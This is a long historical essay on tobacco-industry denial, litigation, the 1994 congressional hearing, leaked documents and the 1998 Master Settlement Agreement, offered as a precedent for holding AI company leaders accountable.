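# Tobacco and fossil-fuel accountability campaigns as precedents for targeting AI leaders

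## Tobacco's denial and forty years of lost lawsuits, 1953–1993

Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have proposed that legislators, courts and campaigners treat the heads of those companies as they once treated tobacco and oil executives, by questioning them under oath, publishing their internal papers, suing them and publicly naming them as responsible for harm. The critics mostly mean Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Whether the critics are right depends on what the earlier campaigns achieved and whether the charge against the tobacco and oil executives fits these four men.

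The concealment model charges that companies knew of a harm and denied it in public, and that the denial delayed action while people got hurt. Its fit with AI is doubtful because several AI executives warn in public about their own technology. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts cigarette makers, who kept asking for more evidence of a present harm, with AI executives, who point to enormous future ones. He sees the warnings as a diversion from documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes.

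Campaigners against tobacco and oil relied on six tactics. Legislators held hearings at which executives testified under oath. Leaks and court orders brought internal documents into the open. Governments sued, and the largest group of suits ended in the Master Settlement Agreement, which 46 US states and the large cigarette companies signed in November 1998. Prosecutors opened criminal investigations. Health bodies paid for counter-advertising, meaning public messages against a product or its makers. Shareholders pressured boards with resolutions and votes.

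Any of these can change a company's conduct at one level without changing the others. The company may change what it says, for instance by admitting that its product causes cancer. It may change how it sells. Or its product may do less harm, which for cigarettes means fewer sick and dead smokers. In the 1950s and 1960s, the cigarette makers greatly changed how they sold, advertising filters and low-tar brands heavily and moving their customers towards them. But the milder smoke was easier to draw into the lungs, so smokers lost whatever health benefit the new designs might have brought.

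In the four decades before 1994, legal action against the tobacco industry consisted mainly of private lawsuits in which sick smokers or bereaved families sued manufacturers for damages, and almost all of these suits failed.

### How the companies organised the denial

Medical studies linking smoking to disease go back to the 1920s. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that lung-cancer patients in London hospitals smoked at far higher rates than other patients there. Newspapers widely covered the experiments on mice that followed.

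In December 1953 the chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. PBS's *A Council of War* dates the meeting to 15 December, while TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates it to 14 December. Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, had organised it, and the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton was there to advise. According to the firm's memos, excerpted by PBS, the executives wanted a wholly "pro cigarette" campaign. Hill & Knowlton's staff described the cancer findings as "a serious problem of public relations" and regretted that nobody could stop people from taking an interest in their health.

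The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, to sponsor science. Hill & Knowlton ran it from an office one floor below its own in the Empire State Building. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the committee had a first-year budget of $1.2 million and that 23 Hill & Knowlton employees worked for it. The same article reprints questions that the firm suggested to the executives on 24 December: why lung cancer had risen most among men when the greatest rise in smoking seemed to be among women, and what the smoking habits of long-lived public leaders were. A scientist could honestly ask either question, but Hill & Knowlton chose them because they drew attention away from cigarettes as a cause.

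On 4 January 1954 the committee announced its formation in a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which ran in 448 newspapers in 258 cities and reached an estimated 43 million Americans. *Jan. 4, 1954 : TIRC Announced*, an archive copy with notes from later litigation, lists fourteen tobacco companies and trade associations as sponsors. The sponsors told readers that distinguished authorities saw no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, that they believed their products were "not injurious to health", and that they would pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". That year George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, promised in a speech that the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it had any thought that it was selling something harmful.

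It is less clear than later retellings suggest that tobacco executives knew in 1953 that smoking caused cancer. Edwin Jacobs, an industry lawyer, recalled that many company officials then thought the cancer claims were unfounded and expected science to refute them. But Claude Teague, a young chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers that year and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. His colleague Alan Rodgman wrote in 1956 that several compounds in Camel smoke, some of them carcinogenic, had to be removed. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist toured laboratories inside and outside the industry in the United States and Canada, and reported that all but one of the people his party met believed smoking caused lung cancer.

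By the end of the decade, the claim that the companies knew is hard to dispute. It's harder to say what any particular president or chairman knew, which matters for individual liability, an executive's personal legal responsibility as distinct from the company's. A chemist's memo can help show what a company knew, but it doesn't show that the chairman read it. Whatever they knew, the chairmen kept up their denials. Joseph Cullman of Philip Morris said on national television in 1971 that his company did not believe cigarettes were hazardous.

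The research programme kept open the question of whether smoking causes cancer but did little to answer it. The companies chose the members of its scientific advisory board, and the first board included nobody known to favour the cancer hypothesis. The board's chairman, Clarence Cook Little, testified in a 1960 case that the committee had run no studies of tobacco smoke because nobody had proved smoke carcinogenic. When researchers surveyed the council's grantees in 1989, only one in six said that their work had anything to do with smoking and health. In a later suit, the Department of Justice (2003) charged that the companies had followed their lawyers' recommendations on which of the council's "special projects" to approve. *Taming Tobacco*, a 2026 blog essay that compares the cigarette makers with technology companies, interprets the denial as an attempt to create enough uncertainty to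 make politicians hesitate, rather than to disprove the science.

The industry's private record is blunter about nicotine than about cancer. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote in an internal memo, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." The statement carries more weight from a general counsel than it would from a laboratory chemist. The public did not learn of the memo until 1994, the same year the heads of the companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. For three decades, juries decided smokers' cases without seeing the memo, though whether smokers were free to stop was a major issue in those cases.

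### Why smokers lost

Smokers began suing tobacco companies in 1954. Levin (1987), in *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation*, counted nearly 300 suits since the 1950s, and by the mid-1980s the companies had never lost a verdict or paid a settlement. Of the roughly 150 suits that ended in the 1950s and 1960s, only 10 or 15 reached a jury verdict or a judge's ruling for the industry. In most of the others, the plaintiff gave up. *Tobacco Litigation Trials*, an encyclopedia entry, gives a wider range of 300 to 800 suits by the late 1980s, with fewer than 30 tried. Lawyers usually speak of two waves of suits, and smokers received nothing from either. Douglas, Davis and Beasley (2006), in *Epidemiology of the third wave of tobacco litigation in the United States*, date these waves to 1954–1973 and 1983–1992.

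This losing record was unusual for product-liability suits, which claim that a product caused injury because it was defective or sold without adequate warning. Levin cites an estimate by Rand Corporation analysts that plaintiffs won nearly half of the product-liability cases that went to trial. The same kind of suit that failed against cigarette makers drove Manville, the asbestos company, into bankruptcy, even though most asbestos workers with lung cancer would probably have avoided the disease had they not also smoked.

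Tobacco companies won these cases partly through the defence of assumption of risk, which holds that the injured person knew the danger and accepted it. The defence suited cigarettes well because people had called them "coffin nails" long before any official warning, the rush to filters in the 1950s suggested that smokers were worried, and every pack carried a caution from 1966. Murray Bring, a lawyer for Philip Morris, said the question was whether someone who had chosen to smoke, fully aware of the alleged risks, should collect damages after falling ill.

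The word "alleged" mattered because in the same courtrooms the companies maintained that no scientist had proved that smoking caused any disease, let alone the plaintiff's. George Newton, a lawyer for the parent company of R.J. Reynolds, told Levin that he conceded only that people were "aware of the claimed risks". Richard Daynard, a law professor who helped plaintiffs' lawyers, called it a heads-I-win, tails-you-lose defence: cigarettes aren't dangerous, and anyone who believes us deserves to die of them. The contradiction did the companies little damage, because jurors could doubt everything the companies said about science and still think that the smoker should have stopped. Better science made the danger easier to prove, but it also made it harder for smokers to plead ignorance.

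Two developments gave plaintiffs some hope in the 1980s. The first was that many states had dropped the older rule that a person who had knowingly run a risk could recover nothing. They had moved to comparative fault, under which a jury divides the blame in percentages and the company pays its share, though in most of these states only if that share is at least half. The second was the argument that smokers were addicted. Marc Edell, who represented smokers in eight New Jersey cases, argued that dependence on nicotine undermines will and judgment even in people who could in principle quit. The industry's lawyers replied that 35 million Americans had quit since 1964, most without clinical help, and asked whether any jury would consider cigarettes comparable to heroin. But Brown & Williamson's general counsel had written in 1963 that nicotine is addictive.

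The tobacco companies also had a strategy of making litigation as expensive as possible and never offering a settlement, which Rabin (1992) describes in *A Sociolegal History of the Tobacco Tort Litigation*. Plaintiffs' lawyers in these cases worked for contingency fees, a share of the winnings and nothing if they lost, so they paid for each extra deposition and appeal themselves, years before any possible return. J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, boasted in a memo, paraphrasing General Patton, that the company had won by making "that other son of a bitch spend all [of] his" money.

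The cigarette makers resisted every motion and appealed every ruling they could because they realised that a few losses could bring a great many more claims, according to a Los Angeles Times (1994) article on Brown & Williamson. With tens of millions of customers, they had reason to spend more on defending a case than the claim was worth, to discourage other lawyers from suing.

Secrecy also helped the companies win. Through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, a few plaintiffs' lawyers had obtained tens of thousands of internal papers by 1987. But the companies said the papers contained trade secrets, and judges put many of them under protective orders that kept the public and other smokers from reading them. Companies also claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. The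 Los Angeles Times (1997) reported on judges who rejected such claims, including one who noted that papers R.J. Reynolds was withholding might show that the company knew nicotine was addictive.

In a 1969 memo, Reynolds research director Murray Senkus assured the company's legal department that he would remove research reports from the files once that became necessary to defend lawsuits. When the memo later came out at a trial, the Associated Press reported that no evidence that day suggested the company had done so.

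The record gives reason to doubt that these causes carry equal weight. Makers of asbestos and drugs could also hire expensive lawyers, and they lost. Cigarettes were different because their victims had bought them for pleasure, year after year, despite public warnings. The *Harvard Law Review* objected at the time that the companies had made a choice too, by selling a product that most experts considered dangerous. But jurors weighing one smoker's life against one company's conduct seldom saw enough of that conduct for the objection to matter.

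### How the warning label became a shield

The companies' best defence came from a health measure. In January 1964 the Surgeon General's advisory committee reported that smoking was a hazard serious enough to call for action. The Federal Trade Commission then issued a rule, due to take effect in 1965, that would have required every pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Several states began drafting their own requirements.

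Congress intervened before the rule took effect. The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of July 1965 required packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" from 1 January 1966. This wording dropped the rule's references to death and cancer. The Act required no warning in advertisements and barred regulators from requiring one until mid-1969. Michael Pertschuk, who worked on the bill as a young Senate aide and later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, told Levin that the industry "basically wrote the statute".

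In 1969 Congress strengthened the label to state that smoking "is dangerous" and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. Since 1967 the Federal Communications Commission had required stations that ran cigarette commercials to give time to anti-smoking messages, an early form of counter-advertising. The ban on commercials ended that obligation. Congress also rewrote the clause on state law to bar states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes.

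The label helped the companies in court in two ways. It was evidence that smokers had assumed the risk, since they handled a printed warning every day. It also supported a defense of preemption, the rule that federal law can block claims made under state law. The companies argued that Congress had wanted smokers "adequately informed" and had chosen the words to inform them, so no jury could call those words inadequate. They said a damages award for poor warnings would in effect require a better warning, which Congress had ruled out. Plaintiffs answered that Congress could have expressly barred private lawsuits but hadn't, and that nothing in the Act stopped a company from telling customers more in other ways.

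The industry probably did not plan this from the start. Pertschuk insisted that nobody involved in Congress had thought about private lawsuits. The companies had been fighting smokers in court since the 1950s but seem not to have raised the preemption defence until the 1980s, according to a footnote in the US Supreme Court's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1992). They probably lobbied for a weak label to avoid a strong one, and their lawyers later realised they could also use it as a defence in court.

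The two Acts changed what the companies printed on their packs and banned their broadcast advertising, but the companies continued their denials. Congress passed the Acts under pressure from regulators and the Surgeon General, and the smokers' lawsuits played no visible part. The share of adults who smoked had fallen to about 30 percent by 1987, and Americans bought 583 billion cigarettes in 1986, the fewest since 1972. The Surgeon General still estimated that smoking caused more than 300,000 premature deaths a year.

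### Cipollone v. Liggett

Rose Cipollone of New Jersey began smoking in 1942. On 1 August 1983, ill with lung cancer, she and her husband sued three cigarette manufacturers, and he continued the suit after she died in 1984. Their lawyers, Edell and his colleagues, spent far more on the case than earlier plaintiffs' lawyers had. They used the money for discovery, and obtained more internal documents and more testimony from company officials than anyone had before. The complaint covered nearly every available legal theory: defective design, failure to warn, broken promises in advertising, fraud and conspiracy. It did not seek to hold any executive individually liable.

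Before the trial, Judge H. Lee Sarokin rejected the companies' preemption defence in 1984, but the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reinstated it in 1986. Sarokin then had to dismiss parts of the case, and did so with evident anger. He wrote that a single industry "may speak what is untrue, may conceal what is true" and escape liability by attaching the required warnings. His ruling meant that the claims about warnings, fraud and conspiracy could not rest on the companies' advertising, promotion or public relations after 1 January 1966.

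The trial lasted four months. In June 1988 the jury found that Liggett had failed in its duty to warn before 1966 and had broken express warranties, the safety promises in its advertisements. It awarded the husband $400,000 for his own losses from the broken promises but gave Rose Cipollone's estate nothing, because it held her 80 percent responsible for her illness. In the ten or so states with "pure" comparative fault, the same finding would have left the estate a fifth of its damages.

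The jury also rejected every claim of fraud and conspiracy, even though it had seen more internal documents than any jury before it. This suggests that such documents are not enough on their own to persuade a jury. However, the jurors could not consider most of the companies' public conduct after 1965.

Lawyers also had little financial incentive to sue. A lawyer on the customary one-third share would have made about $133,000 from the award, after five years and a four-month trial against three companies. Even that fee was lost when the Third Circuit ordered a new trial in 1990.

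On 24 June 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law preempted some damages claims against cigarette makers but not others. It held that the 1965 Act stopped legislatures and agencies from prescribing other warnings but did not block damages suits. The 1969 Act did block some, the Court reasoned, because a jury's award can govern a company's behaviour as effectively as a regulation can, and so counts as a "requirement" of state law. But it blocked only claims that depended on a duty based on smoking and health and concerned with advertising or promotion. Justice John Paul Stevens considered each claim separately.

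| What the smoker alleges about conduct after the 1969 Act | Result in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Advertising or promotion should have carried more or clearer warnings | Blocked |
| Advertising undercut the official warning by playing down the danger | Blocked |
| The company tested or researched its product negligently | Open |
| The company broke an express promise about its product | Open |
| The company lied about material facts, or hid them where the law required disclosure outside advertising | Open |
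| The companies conspired to deceive the public | Open |

Only four of the nine justices agreed with this entire scheme. Three would have blocked none of the claims and two would have blocked all of them, so seven justices voted to allow the open claims and six voted to block the blocked ones.

The reasoning that left some claims open mattered more than the number left open. Stevens wrote that the duty not to deceive binds every seller, so it isn't a duty "based on smoking and health". Printing the required label therefore protected a company from claims that its advertising didn't warn people enough, but not from claims that it lied. The same distinction later helped deception claims, which allege that a company misled the public or buyers, usually under a state's consumer-protection law. In *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), the US Supreme Court relied on it to let smokers of "light"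 cigarettes sue under Maine's statute. Public nuisance, a claim that conduct unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety, was a theory for governments, which had not yet sued when Stevens wrote.

After 1992, the law favoured plaintiffs who could prove concealment over those who could prove only that a dangerous product had hurt them. This was a serious threat to cigarette companies, which had forty years of denials on record, but it would be a smaller threat to a defendant who had been warning the public all along.

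The Cipollone family could have retried the surviving claims. Their lawyers concluded that they could not afford another trial and dropped the case, and Liggett never paid the $400,000.

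## How the tobacco executives were named, and what it cost them, 1994–1998

Before 1994, tobacco executives had denied under oath that smoking was harmful, without much consequence. In 1993 a Florida lawyer suing for $5 billion on behalf of flight attendants questioned top officers of several companies. According to the Roanoke Times (1993), they swore that smoking isn't addictive and doesn't conclusively cause cancer. The next spring seven chief executives gave Congress much the same answers, seated in a row before television cameras. By the end of 1998 the industry had agreed to pay the states $246 billion and all seven men had left their posts, but none of them had faced a criminal charge or paid any of the money.

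### The hearing of 14 April 1994

In February 1994 David Kessler, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said cigarette makers might be controlling nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted. If they were, his agency could regulate cigarettes as drugs. Henry Waxman, a California Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on health, pursued the question. On 31 March he released a 1983 study of nicotine in rats by Victor DeNoble, a Philip Morris scientist. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Waxman would also call the heads of seven companies to testify. Philip Morris denied that its research had found nicotine addictive or that it had suppressed the results.

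The executives had strong legal reasons to deny that nicotine was addictive, whatever they privately thought. Admitting it would have helped the FDA claim authority over their product and weakened their defence that smokers had knowingly accepted the risk.

*Nicotine and Tobacco*, a transcript from the PBS documentary series Frontline, lists the seven executives: William Campbell of Philip Morris USA, James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds, Andrew Tisch of Lorillard, Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson, Edward Horrigan of Liggett, Donald Johnston of American Tobacco and Joseph Taddeo of U.S. Tobacco, which made snuff and chewing tobacco. Waxman asked them to stand, raise their right hands and take the oath together. He said the chief executives of the country's tobacco companies had never before testified jointly to Congress.

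Their opening statements were mainly about manufacturing. Campbell said filters and processing reduced nicotine, and that his company had lost $300 million trying to sell a cigarette with almost no nicotine. He compared nicotine to the caffeine in coffee and said nobody gets arrested for driving under the influence of cigarettes. James Johnston asked the members whether they would rather fly with a pilot who had just smoked or one who had just taken heroin. Both men stressed that some 40 million Americans had quit, nearly all without help. Johnston accused the industry's critics of seeking "back-door prohibition".

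Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, then asked each man, yes or no, whether he believed nicotine was not addictive. Campbell answered, "I believe nicotine is not addictive, yes." James Johnston replied that cigarettes and nicotine "clearly do not meet the classic definitions of addiction", because they don't intoxicate, and Wyden took that as a no. The other five gave almost the same answer as Campbell.

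The executives were more evasive about disease. The second part of Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco* records that Waxman asked Johnston about the Surgeon General's estimate that smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. Johnston rejected the figure as "computer generated" but had none of his own. He said smoking "may" cause lung cancer, but that he did not know whether it did. Tisch stood by his deposition testimony that he did not believe smoking caused cancer. When Waxman asked, Tisch said he understood how isolated that left him from the scientific community.

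Several members also pressed the companies for their research. The Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* reports that the executives reluctantly agreed to hand over all their animal studies, notes, internal memoranda and other data. James Johnston refused to give up anything containing trade secrets until Waxman threatened him with a subpoena. The trade-secrets argument had worked much better in court, and a congressional committee, unlike a plaintiff, didn't have to pay for years of discovery.

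Campbell called the session "theater bordering on circus". This was partly fair, since the members had expected the answers and wanted to show the executives giving them. Congress learned little about nicotine from the hearing, but the industry's denial was now tied to seven named people who had each sworn to it.

### The leaked papers and the men who explained them

The most damaging documents came from Merrell Williams, not from Waxman's demand. Williams was a paralegal who sorted Brown & Williamson's papers at a law firm working for the company, and he secretly copied about 4,000 pages before the firm dismissed him. Frontline's chronology *The Criminal Case* traces what happened next. In May 1994 Richard Scruggs, a plaintiffs' lawyer from Mississippi, hand-delivered copies to Waxman. The New York Times published some of them on 7 May, 23 days after the hearing. On 12 May Stanton Glantz,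 a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of papers from a sender identified only as "Mr. Butts".

Williams copied the papers before the executives testified, but the hearing made the leak far more newsworthy. The papers included the 1963 memo in which the company's general counsel called nicotine addictive, which reporters could now compare with Sandefur's sworn answer. The New York Times story, which the Roanoke Times reprinted as *Tobacco Company Kept Studies Quiet* (1994), described how Brown & Williamson's executives had debated in 1963 whether to tell the Surgeon General what they knew about the hazards of cigarettes, and decided not to.

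Brown & Williamson went to court to get the documents back from the university and lost. In July 1995 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a series of articles based on them. One of these, *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995), covers 22 years in which staff at Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco, researched the effects of nicotine and commented on them. It draws on the box of documents sent anonymously to Glantz, papers from Congress and the private files of a former British American Tobacco officer. This was strong evidence about one corporate group, but much weaker evidence about what the heads of the other companies believed.

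Investigators also need someone to explain old papers. Jeffrey Wigand was Brown & Williamson's vice president for research until the company fired him in March 1993. In 1994 he began meeting secretly with FDA officials and told them about Y-1, a tobacco plant that a contractor had genetically engineered for the company to contain about twice the usual nicotine. FDA investigators then visited the company's offices and asked whether it did any genetic work on nicotine, without revealing what they knew. Bergman and Zill's *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry* reports that the first answer was no. Growing Y-1 was legal, but misleading a federal agency about it could be a crime.

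In November 1995 Wigand gave a sealed deposition in Mississippi's lawsuit. He testified that Brown & Williamson used ammonia compounds to strengthen nicotine's effect on the brain, cut damaging passages from documents, and shipped papers abroad to keep them out of reach of American courts. He also said that Sandefur had lied to Congress about addiction. The company sued him. CBS had interviewed him that August for *60 Minutes* but held the story back for fear of a lawsuit. It broadcast the interview in February 1996, according to a transcript in the Congressional Record (1996). By then Wigand had discovered what *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner, 1996) calls a vicious campaign against him.

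Wigand had an obvious grievance against the man who had dismissed him, and a defence lawyer would have used it to discredit Wigand. But he wasn't the only insider who contradicted the testimony. William Farone, who had spent eight years as a senior scientist at Philip Morris, watched the hearing at home in California. He told the Washington Post Magazine, in *Reengineering the Cig* (1999), that he had never heard anyone at the company say nicotine wasn't addictive or that smoking didn't cause cancer, and that people there argued about how to reduce the risk.

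The documents also led to further witnesses, including Gary Huber, who had run an industry-funded research programme at Harvard. The companies cut off his funding after he produced emphysema in animals. Years later Ron Motley, a lawyer working for several states, showed him an internal paper indicating that the industry had already got the same result by 1969 and never told him. Huber agreed to testify for the states.

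### Why the states could sue where smokers had failed

Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the companies on 23 May 1994, a little over two weeks after the first Brown & Williamson stories. The idea for the lawsuit predated the leak. Weinstein and Nelson (1996), in *Untested Theory Becoming Tobacco Firms' Top Threat*, credit it to four old friends from law school, including Moore and Scruggs, who were looking for a way around the defence that smoking was a personal choice.

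The state sued for its own losses, the money it had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. If it had sued on the patients' behalf, the companies could have argued that the smokers had assumed the risk. But the state had not smoked, and the law required it to pay the bills regardless of the patients' choices. Moore also filed in a court of equity, where a judge decides without a jury, and his claims included public nuisance.

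The suits also made causation easier to prove. A company can always question whether cigarettes caused one man's cancer, but it is much harder to deny that they caused some share of the illness among hundreds of thousands of Medicaid patients. Courts let the states combine these cases, though in some private class actions they had refused to let smokers do the same, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Cigarette Makers Denounce Suit as Official Hypocrisy* (1999). The companies' old strategy of making litigation too expensive stopped working once a single claim was worth billions of dollars and a state was bringing it.

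The companies had a response to the claim that smoking cost governments money. Smokers pay excise taxes, and because they die younger, they draw less in pensions and avoid the costs of later illnesses. When the federal government brought its own suit in 1999, the industry cited a Congressional Research Service analysis which found that smokers impose no net cost on the government. The argument is respectable economics, but few lawyers would want to tell a jury that their client's product saves money by killing people early. No jury ever returned a verdict on a state's claim, so the strength of the states' theory remains uncertain.

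Forty states had sued by June 1997. Minnesota's case did the most to make documents public, because its lawyers spent years fighting the companies' objections to discovery. Judges there and in Florida also got documents released by applying the crime-fraud exception, under which a client loses attorney-client privilege if it used its lawyers to further a crime or fraud. Judge Sarokin had tried this in 1992 in *Haines*, a New Jersey smoker's case, but the appeals court removed him from the case for bias after he called the industry "the king of concealment and disinformation" in his ruling.

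Millions of pages became available as a result. The Spokesman-Review described papers that surfaced around a Minnesota release in December 1997. The papers showed that by 1958 the four major companies and their lawyers had agreed to share cancer literature that would help them defend lawsuits, and that in 1980 British American Tobacco considered breaking with the other companies and admitting that smoking causes cancer. Minnesota's case went to trial in January 1998, and the companies settled with the state for about $6 billion on 8 May, before the jury reached a verdict.

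Minnesota's work also helped people outside its case. A member of the federal criminal task force told Bergman and Zill that the state had "litigated all the issues raised by the industry to block discovery", which saved prosecutors a lot of time. In the 1980s, a smoker's lawyer had to win these arguments again in each new court.

### The deal that failed and the one that held

On 20 June 1997 the companies and a group of attorneys general announced a national settlement worth $368.5 billion. Moore had led the negotiations for the states. An industry lawyer, Meyer Koplow, told senators that the companies did not want to "spend every day, everywhere, litigating about everything with everyone". This is probably the best short explanation of why they negotiated, though they must also have been thinking about the criminal investigation. Their lawyers later tried to add clauses to the legislation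 that would limit the companies' exposure.

The deal would have blocked future class actions as well as state suits, so it needed an act of Congress, where the 1994 testimony became an obstacle. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Deal Caught in Snag* describes a Senate hearing a week after the announcement at which members were angry that the executives still had not admitted nicotine was addictive. Joseph Biden said he was unlikely to vote for any settlement unless the executives admitted they had lied. Moore begged the committee not to delay. He argued that the states might win every lawsuit and still not obtain the deal's public health measures, since a court awarding Medicaid costs wouldn't also ban smoking in offices.

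Senators then demanded tougher terms, and in April 1998 the companies withdrew, led by Steven Goldstone, the chief executive of RJR Nabisco. Lorillard backed him, saying it would be "irresponsible" to accept what Congress was proposing, according to California Healthline's *Settlement*. The bill died in the Senate that June. By then Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had settled separately for about $40 billion in total.

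On 23 November 1998 the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. It was a contract, so it did not need congressional approval, and it was much narrower than the 1997 plan.

| | National deal of June 1997 (never took effect) | Master Settlement Agreement, November 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | $368.5 billion, most of it over 25 years | $206 billion over about 25 years, with yearly payments continuing after that |
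| Advertising | No outdoor advertising, sports sponsorship or logo merchandise | No billboards, transit advertising, cartoon characters or logo merchandise; one brand sponsorship a year for each company |
| Warning labels | Larger and blunter | Unchanged |
| Smoking at work | Ban at most sites | Not covered |
| FDA power over nicotine | Some, but hard to use | None |
| Claims blocked | State suits and class actions | State suits |
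| Suits by individual smokers | Still possible | Still possible |

The yearly payments rise with inflation and fall when the companies ship fewer cigarettes. The companies raised prices to cover them, so in practice smokers paid. Some of the money went to a new foundation for anti-smoking advertising.

The other advertising terms barred the companies from targeting young people and from paying to have cigarettes appear in films, and allowed free samples only in places closed to minors. Magazine advertisements, shop displays and discounts remained legal. The companies also had to dissolve three bodies they had used to fund research or argue their case: the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research. They had to keep the documents from the state suits on public websites, at their own expense, until 2010.

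In return, the states gave up their existing and any future claims for the cost of treating smokers. The release also protected the companies' officers and directors, but it covered only civil claims, so prosecutors could still bring criminal charges.

Most of these terms changed how the companies sold cigarettes, and one clause forbade them to misrepresent the health effects of their products. But the agreement did not require any company or executive to admit that smoking causes disease or that the earlier denials had been false. Biden's condition had lapsed with the deal he had attached it to.

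### Why nobody faced a perjury charge

The seven executives had been under investigation for most of this time. In May 1994 Marty Meehan, a Massachusetts congressman and former prosecutor, and several colleagues asked the Justice Department to examine the new evidence, and the department opened a perjury inquiry in July. That December Meehan sent Attorney General Janet Reno a 111-page memorandum. *Meehan Memo* (Meehan, 1994) named all seven chief executives as possible targets, along with three of their colleagues, several trade bodies, a law firm and Hill & Knowlton. Meehan wanted prosecutors to consider fraud, conspiracy and racketeering as well as perjury.

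The perjury statute made the executives hard to prosecute. It punishes a witness who swears to something material "which he does not believe to be true", with up to five years in prison. If a witness says he was in Chicago on Tuesday, a prosecutor can prove he was in New York and argue that he must have known it. But the executives had testified about their own beliefs. Proof that nicotine is addictive, however strong, would not show that Tisch's statement was false, because he could have been sincere and wrong, so a prosecutor would have had to prove what he believed.

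Wyden had made perjury harder to prove by asking each man what he believed. Prosecutors would have had more to work with if he had asked about events, such as whether Sandefur had read his company's research on nicotine, or whether anyone at Philip Morris had told Campbell that its scientists thought smokers were dependent. Documents and colleagues could have confirmed or contradicted the answers.

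The word "addictive" gave the executives a second defense. The Surgeon General's 1964 report had called smoking a habit, and no later report called nicotine addictive until 1988. James Johnston's reference to the "classic" definition therefore had some basis. A jury might have thought his answer evasive, but to convict him it would have had to find that he didn't accept the definition he was using.

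The evidence also varied by executive. Sandefur was the most exposed, since the documents came from his company and his former head of research called him a liar. For the others, prosecutors would have had to infer what a chief executive believed from what his company's scientists knew.

Prosecutors gave up on perjury because a "belief" was so hard to prosecute, according to Bergman and Zill. Bergman had produced the *60 Minutes* interview with Wigand, so he was close to one side of the story, but the explanation fits the statute. By September 1996 the investigation had already widened to cover false statements to Congress and government agencies, and prosecutors had called about a dozen tobacco company employees before a grand jury in Washington, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Widens Tobacco Industry Inquiry*. In 1997 the FBI assigned a full squad of agents. In 1998 Brown & Williamson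 and several of its senior people received letters warning that they could expect indictments, mainly over what they had told the FDA about nicotine and Y-1.

These were better cases than perjury, since the FDA had recorded some of the meetings and the statements concerned what the company had done, but they still came to nothing. The task force found few insiders willing to talk; one investigator said he got more informants from the Mafia. Its lawyers had decided against racketeering charges, which might have let them cover decades of conduct. Without those charges, they had until about April 1999 to charge anyone over the 1994 statements. An earlier inquiry in Brooklyn had bogged down in a million documents, and a person who knew the case thought prosecutors should have tried to prove a few specific crimes instead of piecing together the whole history.

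Reno closed the investigation without charges on 22 September 1999. In five years it had produced one conviction, for a misdemeanour by DNA Plant Technology, the small California company that had engineered Y-1. On the same day the government brought a civil racketeering suit over the industry's decades of denial, which it could win on a lower standard of proof. The Department of Justice's *United States Sues Cigarette Companies to Recover Federal Health Care Costs* (1999) lists companies and industry bodies as defendants, but none of the seven men.

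### The seven men and their successors

By mid-1996 all seven had left the posts they held when they testified. The hearing and the investigation may well have hastened some of these departures, but the departures were not necessarily punishment. Chief executives change often, and Donald Johnston's company ceased to exist as a separate business when Brown & Williamson bought it. Tisch's family controlled Loews, Lorillard's parent company, and he later became its co-chairman.

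The lasting damage was to their reputations. Late in 1994 California's health department ran a television advertisement that showed footage of the executives denying that nicotine was addictive and ended with an announcer asking, "Do they think we're stupid?" A Reynolds executive threatened to sue over the suggestion that they had lied, and the state withdrew the advertisement early in 1995, as the Los Angeles Times recalled in an editorial, *If They Lied, Prosecute*. But the recording of the hearing was public, and other people went on using it.

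Replacing the executives did not at first change what the companies said. Alexander Spears, who succeeded Tisch at Lorillard, and Andrew Schindler, who took over R.J. Reynolds, had both accompanied their bosses to the April 1994 hearing, and Meehan had named both as possible targets. In depositions in 1997, Schindler and other executives repeatedly called smoking only a "risk factor" for cancer and other diseases, acknowledging a statistical link but not a cause. Less than a month earlier, Liggett had broken with the industry and admitted that cigarettes cause cancer. The Seattle Times' *Tobacco Executives Swear Cigarettes Are Not Deadly* (1997) also mentions that Schindler smoked more than a pack a day and had twice tried to quit.

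The new chiefs had the same legal reasons for caution as the old ones, and they also faced a criminal investigation and forty state lawsuits. At the Senate hearing on the failed deal, Edward Kennedy read Koplow one of the warnings the companies had agreed to print, "Cigarettes cause cancer", and asked whether he agreed. Koplow said he personally was "not in a position to give you a precise answer".

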